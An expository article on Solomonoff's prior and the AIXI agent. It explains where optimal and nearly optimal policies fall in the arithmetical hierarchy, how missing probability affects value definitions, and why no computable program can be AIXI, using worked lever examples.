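# How computable are optimal policies under Solomonoff's prior, and what does an agent that approximates them commit to?

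## What are Solomonoff's prior, AIXI and the levels of uncomputability?

Solomonoff's prior assigns a probability to every finite string of symbols, with higher probabilities for strings that short computer programs can print. Ray Solomonoff published it in 1964 as a general method for predicting how a sequence will continue. In 2000, Marcus Hutter extended it from prediction to action with AIXI, an agent that picks the actions with the highest expected reward, averaged over all computable environments with more weight on those with short descriptions. No program can compute either the prior or AIXI exactly. The arithmetical hierarchy ranks problems by how far they are from being computable, and several results about AIXI establish where it falls in that hierarchy.

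### Predicting a sequence

A predictor sees a sequence of 0s and 1s, one symbol at a time, and before each symbol it must state the probability of a 1. The symbols may encode coin tosses, a weather record or the digits of π. A Bayesian predictor starts with a list of hypotheses about the source and gives each a weight. As symbols arrive, it shifts weight towards the hypotheses that gave those symbols higher probability. A hypothesis missing from the list can never gain weight, so the choice of hypotheses matters a great deal. Solomonoff's list includes every computer program.

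The construction needs one fixed universal Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that can run any program. This reference machine reads its input in one direction and writes its output in one direction, so it cannot take back a symbol once printed. Let fair coin flips supply the input. Solomonoff's prior M(x) is then the probability that the output begins with the string x. Coin flips spell out a given program of length ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ), and therefore

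M(x) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all programs p that make the machine print x,

where a program counts only up to the last bit that the machine has read when x is complete.

For a toy calculation, take a machine on which just three programs print anything that begins with 01:

- 00 prints 010101… without end.
- 010 prints 01 and then nothing more.
- 0110 prints 01111… without end.

Their probabilities are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, so M(01) = 7/16. Only the program 00 goes on to print 010, so M(010) = 1/4, and only 0110 goes on to print 011, so M(011) = 1/16. After 01, the predicted probability of a 0 is M(010)/M(01) = 4/7, and that of a 1 is M(011)/M(01) = 1/7. The 0 is more likely because the program that prints it is shorter. On a real reference machine, infinitely many programs print any given string, so the sum has infinitely many terms.

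M predicts well because of a property called dominance. For every computable probability distribution μ over sequences, there is a constant c > 0 such that M(x) ≥ c·μ(x) for every string x. So if μ is the true source, M never assigns the data less than a fixed fraction of their true probability. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, describes the benefit in terms of logarithmic loss, which is −log p when the predictor gave probability p to the symbol that occurred. A mixture's total loss exceeds that of any distribution in the mixture by at most −log of that distribution's weight. If the weight is 2^(−20), the extra loss is at most 20 bits, on every sequence and at every length.

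Changing the reference machine changes M by at most a constant factor across all strings, because any universal machine can simulate any other using a translation program of fixed length. But the constant depends on the two machines. Sterkenburg points out that if someone fixes the string first and then picks the machines, the ratio between the two probabilities can be anything.

### The probability that goes missing

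In the toy calculation, the predictions for the third symbol add up to 5/7. The other 2/7 belongs to the program 010, which printed 01 and then nothing more. M is therefore only a *semimeasure*: the probability of x is at least the sum of the probabilities of x0 and x1, whereas a probability measure requires them to be equal.

No procedure can find all the silent programs and remove them from the list. Suppose a program could list exactly the programs that compute proper measures. One could then mix the listed measures into a single computable predictor and, at each step, compute its forecast and write down a symbol to which it gave a probability of at most 1/2. The resulting sequence is computable, so the list contains a measure that predicts it perfectly, and the mixture should converge on that measure's predictions. But it can't, because it never gives the next symbol a probability above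 1/2. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used this argument in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's programme for a formal logic of induction. Listing *all* programs, including silent ones, is easy, and Sterkenburg treats semimeasures as the formal consequence of requiring a list that a machine can write out.

The meaning of the missing probability is disputed. One interpretation is that it is the chance that the sequence ends or, for an agent, that the agent dies. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes instead that the gap is a defect of the predictor and expresses ignorance. A semimeasure then represents all the proper distributions that give every event at least the probability the semimeasure gives it. In the toy case, the probability of a 0 after 01 could be anything from 4/7 to 6/7, and that of a 1 anything from 1/7 to 3/7. The paper's authors know of no strong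 argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. Sterkenburg goes further and doubts that it has any natural interpretation. He asks why, if binary sequences can encode everything, the end of the universe should not be encoded in the sequence too.

Two repairs produce proper probabilities. Solomonoff's own normalisation divides the missing probability at each step among the possible next symbols in proportion to the probabilities they already have, which turns 4/7 and 1/7 into 4/5 and 1/5. The other repair keeps only the programs whose output never ends and then rescales by a constant. The two agree in the toy case, but they would differ if the program 0110 printed 011 and then stopped. Normalisation would still give a 1 the probability 1/5, because that program was still printing at the third symbol, whereas the endless-output version would give it 0. The endless-output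 version is higher on the scale of uncomputability because knowing which programs will go on for ever is much harder than knowing what they have printed so far.

### Agents, value and AIXI

At each step, an agent takes an action and receives a *percept*, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The *history* is the finite record of actions and percepts so far. A *policy* gives an action for every possible history, and an *environment* gives probabilities for the next percept, given the history and the latest action. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor commands and network packets, and whose percepts are camera and sensor data. Its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached its goal. In this model, the agent is outside its environment, and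 the two interact only through actions and percepts.

The counterpart of M for environments that respond to actions is the universal mixture, ξ. It gives a sequence of percepts, for a given sequence of actions, the probability

ξ = the sum of w(ν) × (probability of the percepts under ν, given the actions),

over all environments ν that a program can approximate from below. The weight w(ν) is 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that specifies ν on the reference machine. One can equally well feed the reference machine coin flips on one tape and the agent's actions on another, and ask how probably it prints the percepts. Actions receive no probabilities of their own. If two actions are open to the agent, each leaves the probability of the percepts so far untouched, and the two continuations together count double. This is why ξ, read as a function of actions and percepts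 together, fails to be a semimeasure, as *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes.

An infinite sum of rewards may have no finite value. *Discounting* deals with this by multiplying the reward at step t by a weight γ_t, chosen so that the weights have a finite sum. The usual choice is geometric, γ_t = γ^t for some γ below 1. With γ = 0.9, the first 44 steps carry about 99 per cent of the total weight, so an agent that plans 44 steps ahead loses almost nothing. Each step's weight stays the same as the step comes nearer, so the agent never revises how much it cares about the reward at step 100.

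The *value* of a policy at a history is its expected discounted reward from then on, divided by the sum of the remaining discount weights so that it lies between 0 and 1. A policy is *optimal* in an environment if no other policy has a higher value at any history. AIXI is an optimal policy for ξ. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, note that at least one such policy exists because rewards are bounded, the discount weights have a finite sum, and there are finitely many actions and percepts. There may be several, since two actions can tie for the highest value and an optimal policy can take either.

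A small case shows the machinery at work. An agent can pull a left or a right lever. In one environment, with a program of two bits, the left lever always pays 1 and the right lever 0. In another, with a program of three bits, the payments are the other way round. The weights 1/4 and 1/8, scaled to add up to 1, become 2/3 and 1/3. Let each step count half as much as the one before, so that the first step carries half of the total weight. Then the policies compare as follows:

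| Policy | Value at the start |
|---|---|
| Left for ever | 2/3 |
| Right for ever | 1/3 |
| Left first, then whichever lever pays | 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6 |
| Right first, then whichever lever pays | 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3 |

The best plan is to try the left lever and switch if it gives no reward. AIXI does the same kind of sum over every environment at once, with no limit on how far ahead it looks.

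Missing probability also affects the value. The definition Leike uses counts the rewards an agent collects until the percepts stop, while Hutter's earlier definition counts only futures that never end. The two agree for proper measures but differ for semimeasures. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of an agent that dies after two steps. Under Hutter's definition, even the rewards from those two steps are left out of the value. Both definitions treat an ending as a stream of zeros, the lowest possible reward. Adding a positive constant to every reward therefore leaves the best policy unchanged when the environment is a proper measure, but can change it when probability is missing, because an early end then loses more reward.

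The choice of reference machine also matters more for agents than for predictors. A predictor can correct its errors because it sees the next symbol whatever it forecast, whereas an agent sees only what follows from the actions it took. Leike shows that for any computable policy whose value stays above some positive constant, there is a reference machine on which AIXI follows that policy, because the resulting prior makes every deviation look disastrous. He concludes that AIXI is a theory of intelligence relative to a choice of prior.

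### Choosing the whole policy before the first percept

There are two ways to read the table of lever policies. In the first, the agent acts, sees what happens, updates its weights and works out the next action afresh. In the second, it uses the prior to compare whole policies before it has seen anything, picks the best one, and then looks up what that policy prescribes for each history. For example, the plan "left first, then whichever lever pays" already specifies what to do if the first pull disappoints. This second way of deciding is called *updateless choice* in the branch of decision theory that studies agents who choose policies rather than single acts.

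The best policy from the start also takes the best action at each history it can reach, provided the environment responds only to the agent's actions and does not predict its policy. Leike states formally that a policy with the highest possible value at the start takes optimal actions at every history it can reach, and that reaching a history does not change the action planned for it. He adds that this depends on the consistent discounting described above.

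The agreement has two gaps. First, a policy that starts by pulling the left lever never reaches a history that begins with a right pull, so evaluating it from the start doesn't constrain what it would do there. AIXI as defined must act well there too. The second gap appears when a policy only has to be nearly best. Suppose that some history has a prior probability of 1/1000. A policy that throws away all reward after that history loses at most 1/1000 as judged from the start, but its value at that history is 0 when it could have been 1. So *ε-optimal*, which means within ε of the best possible value at every history, is a stronger requirement than *optimal from the start* to within ε.

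### Three ways to approach a number

A function is *computable* if some program can calculate its value to any requested accuracy, such as three decimal places, and then stop.

M is not computable, by the same argument that ruled out the list of proper measures. If M were computable, a program could write down at each step a symbol to which M gives a probability of at most 1/2. M would then give the first t symbols a probability of at most 2^(−t), which shrinks towards zero. But the sequence would be computable, and by dominance the probability M gives to the beginnings of a computable sequence never falls below some positive number that depends only on the sequence.

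However, M is *lower semicomputable*, which means that a program can approach it from below with estimates that never decrease. To estimate M(x), it runs all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and adds 2^(−ℓ(p)) whenever a program p finishes printing x. Each estimate is a lower bound, but there is no similar way to bound M(x) from above, because a program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may still produce x.

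Predictions are ratios of two such numbers, M(xy)/M(x), where y is the possible continuation. As the search runs, the estimates of both numbers keep rising, but their ratio can rise or fall. If the search in the toy case finds 0110 first, then 00, then 010, the estimated probability of a 0 after 01 starts at 0, jumps to 4/5 and falls to 4/7. Such a function is *limit computable*, meaning that a program can produce estimates that converge to the right value but gives no signal when they have done so. Leike and Hutter compare it to an algorithm that one can interrupt at any time for a provisional answer. They also propose that any ideal of a perfect agent must be at least limit computable, since otherwise no ordinary program could approach it and it would be useless as a guide to practice.

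### The arithmetical hierarchy

Limit computability is one level of a system that sorts questions about whole numbers, or anything they can encode, by the logical form needed to state them. A question is Σ_n if it can be stated as n alternating quantifiers, beginning with "there is", followed by a condition that a program can check. It is Π_n if the quantifiers begin with "for all", and Δ_n if it has both a Σ_n and a Π_n form.

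| Level | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Δ1 | a program decides it | Is n a prime number? |
| Σ1 | there is | Does a given polynomial equation have a solution in whole numbers? |
| Π1 | for all | Does the equation fail for every choice of whole numbers? |
| Δ2 | both a Σ2 and a Π2 form | Does one equation have a solution and another none? |
| Σ2 | there is, for all | Are there only finitely many pairs of primes that lie d apart? |
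| Π2 | for all, there is | Are there infinitely many such pairs? |
| Σ3 | there is, for all, there is | Does an equation with a parameter n have a solution for all but finitely many n? |

A search through the whole numbers settles a Σ1 question if the answer is yes, and runs forever if the answer is no. The Δ2 example shows why this level coincides with limit computability. The procedure starts with the answer "no", changes it to "yes" if a solution of the first equation turns up, and changes it back permanently if a solution of the second turns up. The answer changes at most twice and ends up right, but someone who reads "yes" cannot tell whether it will change again. Some Σ2 questions cannot be settled even this way. Whatever bound we guess for the prime pairs, a larger pair may appear, and no amount of searching shows that we have found the last one. The Σ3 example adds another search,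 since it says that there is a bound beyond which every n has a solution.

The wording of a question gives only an upper limit on its level. If someone proved that every even gap d separates infinitely many pairs of primes, as many mathematicians suspect, the question of whether a given d does so would drop from Π2 to the lowest level, since a program would only have to check whether d is even. Showing that a question belongs at its level also requires a lower limit, which the word *hard* expresses. A problem is Σ_n-hard if a program can translate every Σ_n question into an instance of that problem with the same answer. The halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops, is Σ1-hard. For instance, to find out whether an equation has a whole-number solution, one can ask whether a program ever stops if it tries all whole numbers in turn and quits at the first solution. Results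 in this field often pair a lower limit with an upper one, such as the upper limit of Δ3 that Leike and Hutter prove for AIXI's policy.

*Halting oracles* describe the same levels in another way. An oracle is an imaginary device that correctly answers every question of a certain kind in one step, and a halting oracle answers whether a given program stops. A program with a halting oracle can decide exactly the Δ2 questions. It cannot decide whether programs with such an oracle stop, and a program with an oracle for that question can decide the Δ3 questions. By Post's theorem, this matches the counting of quantifiers at every level. Sterkenburg observes that Putnam's argument against a universal predictor still works when programs have an oracle, so no level of the hierarchy contains a predictor that succeeds on every pattern of that level.

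### Where M and its variants sit

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) places M and its repaired versions on the scale. A function's level is the level of the question of whether its value is above a given fraction (or, for the Π levels, at or above it).

| Version | Probability of a string | Prediction of what comes next |
|---|---|---|
| M | Σ1 (lower semicomputable), not Δ1 | Δ2 (limit computable), not Σ1 or Π1 |
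| M, normalised | Δ2, not Σ1 or Π1 | Δ2, not Σ1 or Π1 |
| M, endless outputs only | Π2, not Δ2 | Δ3, not Σ2 or Π2 |
| M, endless outputs only, normalised | Δ3, not Σ2 or Π2 | Δ3, not Σ2 or Π2 |

Sterkenburg later found a short argument that the predictions of M are no better than limit computable. Suppose a program could approach these predictions from below. We could then build a sequence by writing 1s until the estimate shows that M gives the next 1 a probability above 1/2, writing a 0 at that point, and repeating. The estimate must pass 1/2 each time, because a sequence that continued with 1s forever would be computable and M would learn it. The sequence we build is also computable, so the predictions of M must converge to the right symbols, but they favoured a 1 at every inserted 0, which is a contradiction. The argument needs estimates from below because an estimate that can only rise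 stays above 1/2 once it passes it, whereas one that merely converges may fall back.

The endless-output version has a higher level of uncomputability because it depends on a Π2 question, whether the program prints something of every length. Its probabilities are limits of sums that fall as the strings grow longer, but a program can only approach each sum from below. To show that these probabilities are not limit computable, Leike and Hutter build a special reference machine. For each number n, the machine has a program that prints a label (n+1 ones and a zero) and then another 0 each time it clears a further stage of a Π2 question about n. If the question is whether infinitely many pairs of primes lie n apart, for example, the program prints a 0 for each new pair. The output is endless exactly when the answer is yes. The rest of the machine treats every string and its mirror image, with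 0s and 1s exchanged, alike. The endless-output probability of the label therefore exceeds that of its mirror image by 2^(−n−2) if the answer is yes, and equals it if the answer is no. If these probabilities were limit computable, every Π2 question would be limit computable too, and some are not.

The proof works for that special machine and leaves open what happens on others. There is reason to think the restriction is not just an accident of the proof. *Aspects of Chaitin's Omega* (2017) surveys the probabilities that a universal machine fed with random bits will behave in various ways. The probability of halting is equally uncomputable on every universal machine, but for behaviours that take two quantifiers to describe, how uncomputable the probability is depends heavily on the machine. A related result by Verónica Becher, Sergio Daicz and Gregory Chaitin, restated in Becher and Grigorieff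 (2005), is that on a slightly different kind of machine, the probability of reading finitely many symbols and printing a finite output is random even relative to the halting problem. A halting oracle is enough to compute every prediction of M to any accuracy, but not to compute that probability.

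## How uncomputable is the best policy?

The arithmetical hierarchy ranks yes-or-no questions, so a policy's level is the level of the question "Does the policy take this action at this history?" This is always a Δ level. A policy takes exactly one action at each history, so it avoids an action exactly when it takes one of the finitely many others. A Σ form of the question therefore yields a Π form at the same level, and vice versa.

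Leike and Hutter derived upper limits on how uncomputable AIXI is in 2015. Leike reworked them for his thesis a year later, and *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017) combined them with the results on M. All three versions start with the level of the best possible value, then cover how much harder it is to pick an action that attains it.

### The best value is a ratio of two limits

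Let h be a history and t the step that comes next. The best value at h is

V*(h) = (the limit of S_m as m grows) / (Γ_t × ξ(h)).

Here Γ_t is the sum of the discount weights from step t onwards, and ξ(h) is the probability of the percepts in h, given the actions in h. S_m is the largest total discounted reward that any plan can collect from step t to step m, with each reward multiplied by the probability of the percepts up to and including it. To find S_m, a program works backwards from step m. For each possible history, it picks the action at step m with the highest expected reward, then the action at step m−1 with the highest expected sum of immediate and later reward, and so on back to step t.

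In the lever example, the discount weights were 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the left lever paid with probability 2/3, so S_1 = 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The agent knows which lever pays from the second step on, so S_2 = 1/3 + 1/4 = 7/12 and S_3 = 7/12 + 1/8 = 17/24. The limit is 5/6, the value in the earlier table.

With the real ξ, a program can only estimate S_m, but its estimates never need to fall, because ξ, like M, is lower semicomputable. Extending the horizon m adds only nonnegative rewards. So by refining its estimates of ξ while extending the horizon, a program can approach the numerator from below, and it can approach the denominator the same way. Their quotient, like the predictions of M, need not rise steadily, but it converges because the denominator is not zero. The best value is therefore limit computable, or Δ2.

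This argument works for any environment, not just ξ, as long as a program can approach both the environment's probabilities and the discount weights from below.

### Why choosing the best action costs a level

Suppose the left lever has value 0.6 and the right lever 0.5. The estimates may fluctuate for a long time, but once each is within 0.04 of its limit, a program that picks the lever with the higher estimate will always pull left. If both values are 0.5, the lever with the higher estimate can keep changing forever, so the program never settles on one, even though either would be optimal. Leike and Hutter remark that choosing between tied actions is easy, but determining whether they are tied is difficult.

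To get a definite policy, they fix an order of preference among the actions and take the first one that no other action beats. With two levers and a preference for the left, the agent pulls right only if the right lever is strictly better. This is true exactly when there is a margin d and a stage k such that, at every stage after k, the estimate for the right lever exceeds the estimate for the left by at least d. Whether such a d and k exist is a Σ2 question. The agent pulls left if they don't, which is a Π2 condition. The policy depends on both, so it is Δ3, one level above the value. The same argument works at every level, so if the best value is Δ_n, some optimal policy is Δ_(n+1).

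The denominator is the same for every action at h, so we can drop it when comparing actions. But whether one rising estimate will end up strictly above another is still a Σ2 question, because the lower one may later catch up.

With a halting oracle, a program can compute every value to any accuracy, so the remaining difficulty is ties. The program can start with the first action on the list and switch whenever it finds a better one. With n actions, it switches at most n − 1 times at any history. But if two actions are tied for best, it keeps comparing them to more and more decimal places and can never determine whether it has made its last switch.

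The theorem shows only that some optimal policy is Δ3. If ties occur at infinitely many histories, an optimal policy can break them in any pattern, including patterns outside the arithmetical hierarchy. A policy's level therefore depends on how the agent breaks ties, and a rule other than a fixed order might give an optimal policy at a lower level.

### Settling for nearly best

An agent that accepts a small loss need not detect ties between the exact values of actions. Leike and Hutter use candidate values from 0 to 1, spaced ε/2 apart. For ε = 0.2, the candidates are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The agent assigns each action a candidate less than ε/2 away from its value and takes the action with the highest candidate. If candidates are equal, it follows the order of preference. A program can check whether they are equal because they come from a finite list of fractions. The chosen action's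 candidate is at least as high as the best action's, and each is less than ε/2 from the action's value, so the agent loses less than ε.

The rule leaves enough slack to avoid the same difficulty when a value lies on the border between two candidates. The nearest candidate is never more than ε/4 away, and the rule allows up to ε/2. So a program can keep a candidate until its estimate has drifted ε/2 away from it, and only then move to the nearest one. Once the estimates have nearly converged, they no longer drift that far, so the candidates stop changing, and so does the action. The policy is therefore limit computable, on the same level as the value.

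This construction has a gap in all three versions. The bound covers a single choice followed by optimal play, but the agent makes such a choice at every step. Take a world with two levers, one that always pays 0.97 and one that always pays 0.5, and let the discount factor be 0.9. Pulling the better lever forever has value 0.97. Pulling the worse lever once and the better one from then on has value 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.97 = 0.923. With ε = 0.2, Leike and Hutter's rule for choosing among suitable candidates gives both actions the candidate 0.9. If the worse lever comes first in the order of preference, the agent pulls it now and, facing the same comparison, at every later step. It therefore gets a value of 0.5 and loses 0.47, more than twice the allowed 0.2.

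The theorem still holds if the tolerance shrinks over time. If the agent allows a loss of ε/2 at the first step, ε/4 at the second, ε/8 at the third and so on, the losses add up to less than ε from any history onwards. In the example, the finer grid separates 0.97 from 0.923 at the first step. The smaller tolerance does not raise the level, and Leike and Hutter let ε shrink to zero at any computable rate. The value of such a policy converges to the best possible value over time.

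### A known environment

The levels drop further if the agent knows its environment and the environment is a proper measure, with no missing probability. The probabilities of all percept strings of a given length then add up to 1, so a program that can approximate them from below can also bound each one from above, by subtracting its lower bounds on the others from 1.

If the discount weights are computable too, the agent can stop planning at a horizon beyond which the remaining weight is at most ε/2. With a discount factor of 0.9 and ε = 0.1, 29 steps are enough. The calculation is then finite, so a program can be an ε-optimal agent.

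Exactly optimal policies are still one level harder to compute than ε-optimal ones, because actions can tie. Suppose that the agent's first observation describes a computer program, and that the agent then pulls one of two levers, a single time. The left lever yields a reward of 1/2 at every later step. The right lever does the same, except that if the program stops, the reward at that step is 1 if the step's number is even and 0 if it is odd. The right lever is therefore better if the program stops at an even step, worse if it stops at an odd step, and equally good if it runs forever. An exactly optimal agent has to pick the better lever however late the program stops. With a discount factor of 0.9, a difference of 1/2 in the seventeenth reward or any later one changes the value by less than 0.01. An agent that accepts ε = 0.01 can therefore run the program for 16 steps and, if it has not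 stopped, pull either lever.

### Rewards from a world that ends

The value used so far is the one that Leike and Hutter call *recursive*, which weights each reward by the probability of the percepts up to it. It is called recursive because the value at one step is the expected sum of the next reward and the value after it, suitably discounted. Hutter's original definition, the *iterative* value, fixes a horizon m, multiplies the *total* reward of each percept string of length m by the probability of the whole string, and then lets m grow. Leike and Hutter describe this as the natural way to adapt the search used by game programs, which score positions at a fixed depth and then search deeper.

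When probability is missing, the two can disagree completely. Leike and Hutter give an example with two actions:

- Action A pays 1, and then the world ends.
- Action B pays 0.01, and then the world goes on forever and pays nothing more.

If the first step carries half of the total discount weight, the recursive value of A is 1/2 and that of B is 0.005. The iterative value of A is also 1/2 at horizon 1, but it is 0 at every later horizon because no percept string that long follows A. The iterative value of B stays at 0.005. An agent that maximises the iterative value therefore takes B and gives up 99 per cent of the reward it could have had. Replacing 0.01 with a smaller positive number brings that share as close to 100 per cent as one likes.

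The formula for the iterative value does not divide by the probability of survival, so Leike and Hutter's description of it as conditioning on surviving forever is a little misleading. Suppose the world has a 1 per cent chance of ending at every step, whatever the agent does. The probability of surviving m steps is 0.99^m, which tends to 0 as m grows, so every policy has an iterative value of 0 and is therefore optimal, including one that refuses every reward.

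This also explains why the iterative value is harder to compute. With the recursive value, rewards already counted are never removed, so events after step m can change the total by at most the discount weight remaining after m. With the iterative value, a world's ending in the distant future cancels today's rewards, so no horizon is long enough to bound the error. The totals can rise as new rewards come in and fall as worlds end.

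A program with a halting oracle can compute the total for any one horizon to any accuracy, but it still has to take the limit over all horizons, with no signal when it is close. The iterative value is therefore Π2 in general, one step above limit computable. Saying that it lies below a number q takes two quantifiers, because it means that there is a number s smaller than q and a horizon m such that, for all longer horizons, the total is at most s. The earlier arguments about policies then apply one level higher, so an exactly optimal policy is Δ4 and an ε-optimal one is Δ3.

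Fixing the agent's lifetime removes the limit over horizons, and with it the extra level. The agent still ignores rewards from a life that ends early, so the definition remains a questionable measure of success. For any single lifetime, say a thousand steps, the best policy is trivially computable, because only finitely many policies differ within that time and some program has the best one built in as a list. Leike and Hutter therefore treat the lifetime as an input and look for one procedure that works for all lifetimes.

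### The levels side by side

The table gives results for AIXI and for agents that know their environment, whether that environment is fully computable or a program can only approach it from below. "Hard" marks a lower limit on how uncomputable the best policy is. These limits hold for specially built reference machines or environments.

| Environment | Value | Horizon | Best policy | ε-optimal policy |
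|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal mixture (AIXI) | recursive | fixed lifetime or discounted | Δ3, Σ1-hard | Δ2, Σ1-hard |
| Universal mixture (AIXI) | iterative | fixed lifetime | Δ3, Σ1-hard | Δ2, Σ1-hard |
| Universal mixture (AIXI) | iterative | discounted | Δ4, Π2-hard | Δ3, Π2-hard |
| Known, approachable from below | recursive | fixed lifetime or discounted | Δ3, Π2-hard | Δ2, Σ1-hard |
| Known, approachable from below | iterative | fixed lifetime | Δ3, Π2-hard | Δ2, Σ1-hard |
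| Known, approachable from below | iterative | discounted | Δ4, Σ3-hard | Δ3, Π2-hard |
| Known, computable measure | either | fixed lifetime or discounted | Δ2 | Δ1 |

For AIXI with the recursive value, the best policy is at most Δ3, but the lower bound is only Σ1, which a limit-computable policy could meet. The abstracts of the 2015 and 2017 papers nevertheless state that AIXI is not limit computable. The tables support this for the iterative value with discounting, where the Π2 lower bound rules out a limit-computable optimal policy and even a limit-computable ε-optimal one. With the recursive value, the matching lower bound is for a particular known environment, not for the universal mixture.

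The three versions agree on every entry they share but arrange the results differently. Only the 2015 paper sets both definitions and both kinds of horizon side by side. It treats the iterative value as standard and introduces the recursive value near the end as a remedy. The thesis and the 2017 paper start from the recursive value, which makes it unnecessary to distinguish a fixed lifetime from discounting, and move the iterative value to a separate table without the rows for fixed lifetimes. The 2015 paper writes V for the iterative value and W for the recursive value, and the two later versions swap these symbols.

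The later versions also add agents that seek knowledge instead of reward. One kind maximises the entropy of its future percepts, and another maximises the information it expects to gain about which environment it is in. With a finite horizon, both have an optimal policy at Δ3 and an ε-optimal one at Δ2, like AIXI with the recursive value. With discounting over an infinite horizon, the general upper bounds that Leike and Hutter prove are one level higher. The problem is similar to the one with the iterative value, since entropy can fall as the horizon grows.

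AIXI's place also depends on how one defines an environment. In the table, a program approaches the probability of a whole string of percepts from below, but one could instead require this for the probability of the *next* percept. Leike and Hutter note that this makes no difference to an agent that knows its environment. It does matter for AIXI, because the mixture of all such environments is no longer lower semicomputable.

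### What an ending is worth

The recursive value has better computability properties, but that alone does not make it the right measure of what an agent should want. It also implicitly treats the end of the interaction as unending zero reward. Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter showed this in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) by adding a death state to an environment with missing probability. The agent enters this state with exactly the missing probability and then receives a reward of 0 forever. Every policy has the same value in the new environment as in the old one. If all other rewards are negative, 0 is the highest reward available, so the agent has a reason to seek death.

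Cole Wyeth and Hutter reach the same value from a different starting point in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. If the missing probability expresses ignorance, the agent faces a family of proper distributions and needs a rule for choosing among policies. They consider a pessimistic rule, which scores each policy by its lowest expected reward over the family. They compute this score with the *Choquet integral*. For rewards that are never negative, it integrates over all thresholds b the probability that the total reward is at least b, counting only the probability that the semimeasure definitely assigns to that outcome. If 0 is a possible reward, the worst continuation of a broken-off history is a run of zeros, so the pessimistic score equals the recursive value.

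The two interpretations come apart if 0 is not a possible reward. In an environment that Wyeth and Hutter call perilous, action 1 always pays 1. Action 2 pays 2, but half of the time the world ends before the reward arrives. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. They calculate the recursive values and note that the pessimistic score of action 2 is higher than its recursive value. Working it out, along with the iterative value, gives the following:

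| Policy | Recursive value | Iterative value | Pessimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always action 2 | 2/3 | 0 | 4/3 |

An agent that believes in death avoids action 2, but the pessimistic agent prefers it. The pessimistic agent takes the silence to be a failure of its predictor, and the worst outcome it then considers possible is a reward of 1 at every later step. So pessimism can lead an agent to choose the riskier action, depending on which rewards the designer has declared possible.

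Wyeth and Hutter also replace the sum of rewards with an arbitrary *utility function*, which assigns a number to each possible history. Some utility functions have no optimal policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t is worth 1 − 1/t, with no discounting. Pressing it one step later is always worth more, but never pressing it is worth 0. Wyeth and Hutter rule out such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous, which roughly means that the distant future makes little difference to the utility.

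If a program can approach the utility of every endless history from below, and utilities are never negative, then the best pessimistic score at the start is lower semicomputable. This is a stronger property than limit computability, but it depends on how one treats endings. If endings are treated as real death and rewards can be negative, the optimal value is in general not lower semicomputable. For instance, if the signs of all rewards are reversed, a program can approach the value only from above.

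Wyeth and Hutter point out that a lower semicomputable value does not directly improve the result for ε-optimal policies, which need only a limit-computable one. The result also holds with negative rewards. Rewards are bounded, so discounting still limits how much the distant future can matter, and a halting oracle can still compute the recursive value to any accuracy.

Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism, and they suggest looking for a well-founded way to normalise the mixture instead. The recursive and iterative values agree when no probability is missing, so normalising would remove the need to choose between them. The policies' level in the arithmetical hierarchy would then depend on the normalisation method. With Solomonoff's normalisation, every prediction can still be computed to any accuracy with a halting oracle, so the upper limits stay at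 Δ3 for an optimal policy and Δ2 for an ε-optimal one. Keeping only the programs whose output never ends raises the predictions to Δ3 and the upper limits for the policies to Δ4 and Δ3, the same as for the iterative value with discounting.

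## Why can no program be AIXI?

If a program computed AIXI, other programs could run it. Leike and Hutter use this to build an environment that contains a copy of the supposed program and gives no reward as long as the agent acts like the copy. The environment is computable, so the universal mixture ξ includes it and AIXI has to take it into account. The assumption that a program computes AIXI therefore leads to a contradiction on every reference machine and under both definitions of value.

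### An environment that simulates the agent

Suppose that some program computes an optimal policy for ξ, and call this policy π. The adversarial environment μ always gives the same observation, and its rewards follow two rules:

- As long as every action matches what π prescribes, the reward is 0.
- From the first action that differs, the reward is 1 at that step and at every later one, whatever the agent does.

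To find the next reward, μ runs the program for π on each earlier history and compares the results with the agent's actions. This always takes finite time, so μ is computable and has positive weight w(μ) in ξ.

Now let π act in μ. It receives 0 at every step, so its actions and these percepts form a single infinite history. Let z_t be the probability that ξ gives to the first t percepts, given the actions. z_t never increases as t grows, and it is always at least w(μ) because μ gives these percepts probability 1. So z_t converges to a limit z ≥ w(μ).

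After t steps, the probability that the zeros go on forever is z/z_t. Any reward the agent still expects comes from the remaining probability, 1 − z/z_t. Since the value never exceeds 1, continuing with π is worth at most 1 − z/z_t, which tends to 0. Leike and Hutter take this step from a more general theorem of Hutter's, which says that as an agent follows a policy, the value ξ gives that policy converges to the policy's true value.

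Deviating is worth more. The value of a policy under a mixture is the average of its values in the individual environments, weighted by how probable each environment is after the history so far. The weight of μ is now w(μ)/z_t, and an agent that deviates in μ gets a reward of 1 from then on. So deviating is worth at least w(μ)/z_t. If π is optimal, continuing must be worth at least as much, which means that

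z_t − z ≥ w(μ) at every step t.

But z_t converges to z, so the left side eventually falls below any positive number. Therefore no computable policy is optimal for ξ.

For instance, suppose w(μ) = 0.001 and z = 0.4. Once z_t has fallen to 0.4005, continuing is worth at most 0.00125 and deviating is worth at least 0.0025. The agent still considers μ very improbable, because an environment that always gives reward 0 fits its experience just as well and probably has a shorter program. It should deviate anyway, because continuing is worth so little.

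The same calculation applies to AIXI. For any computable policy, if AIXI acts in the adversarial environment built for that policy, it cannot imitate the policy forever, because at some point deviating has the higher value. It then deviates and collects a reward of 1 at every later step.

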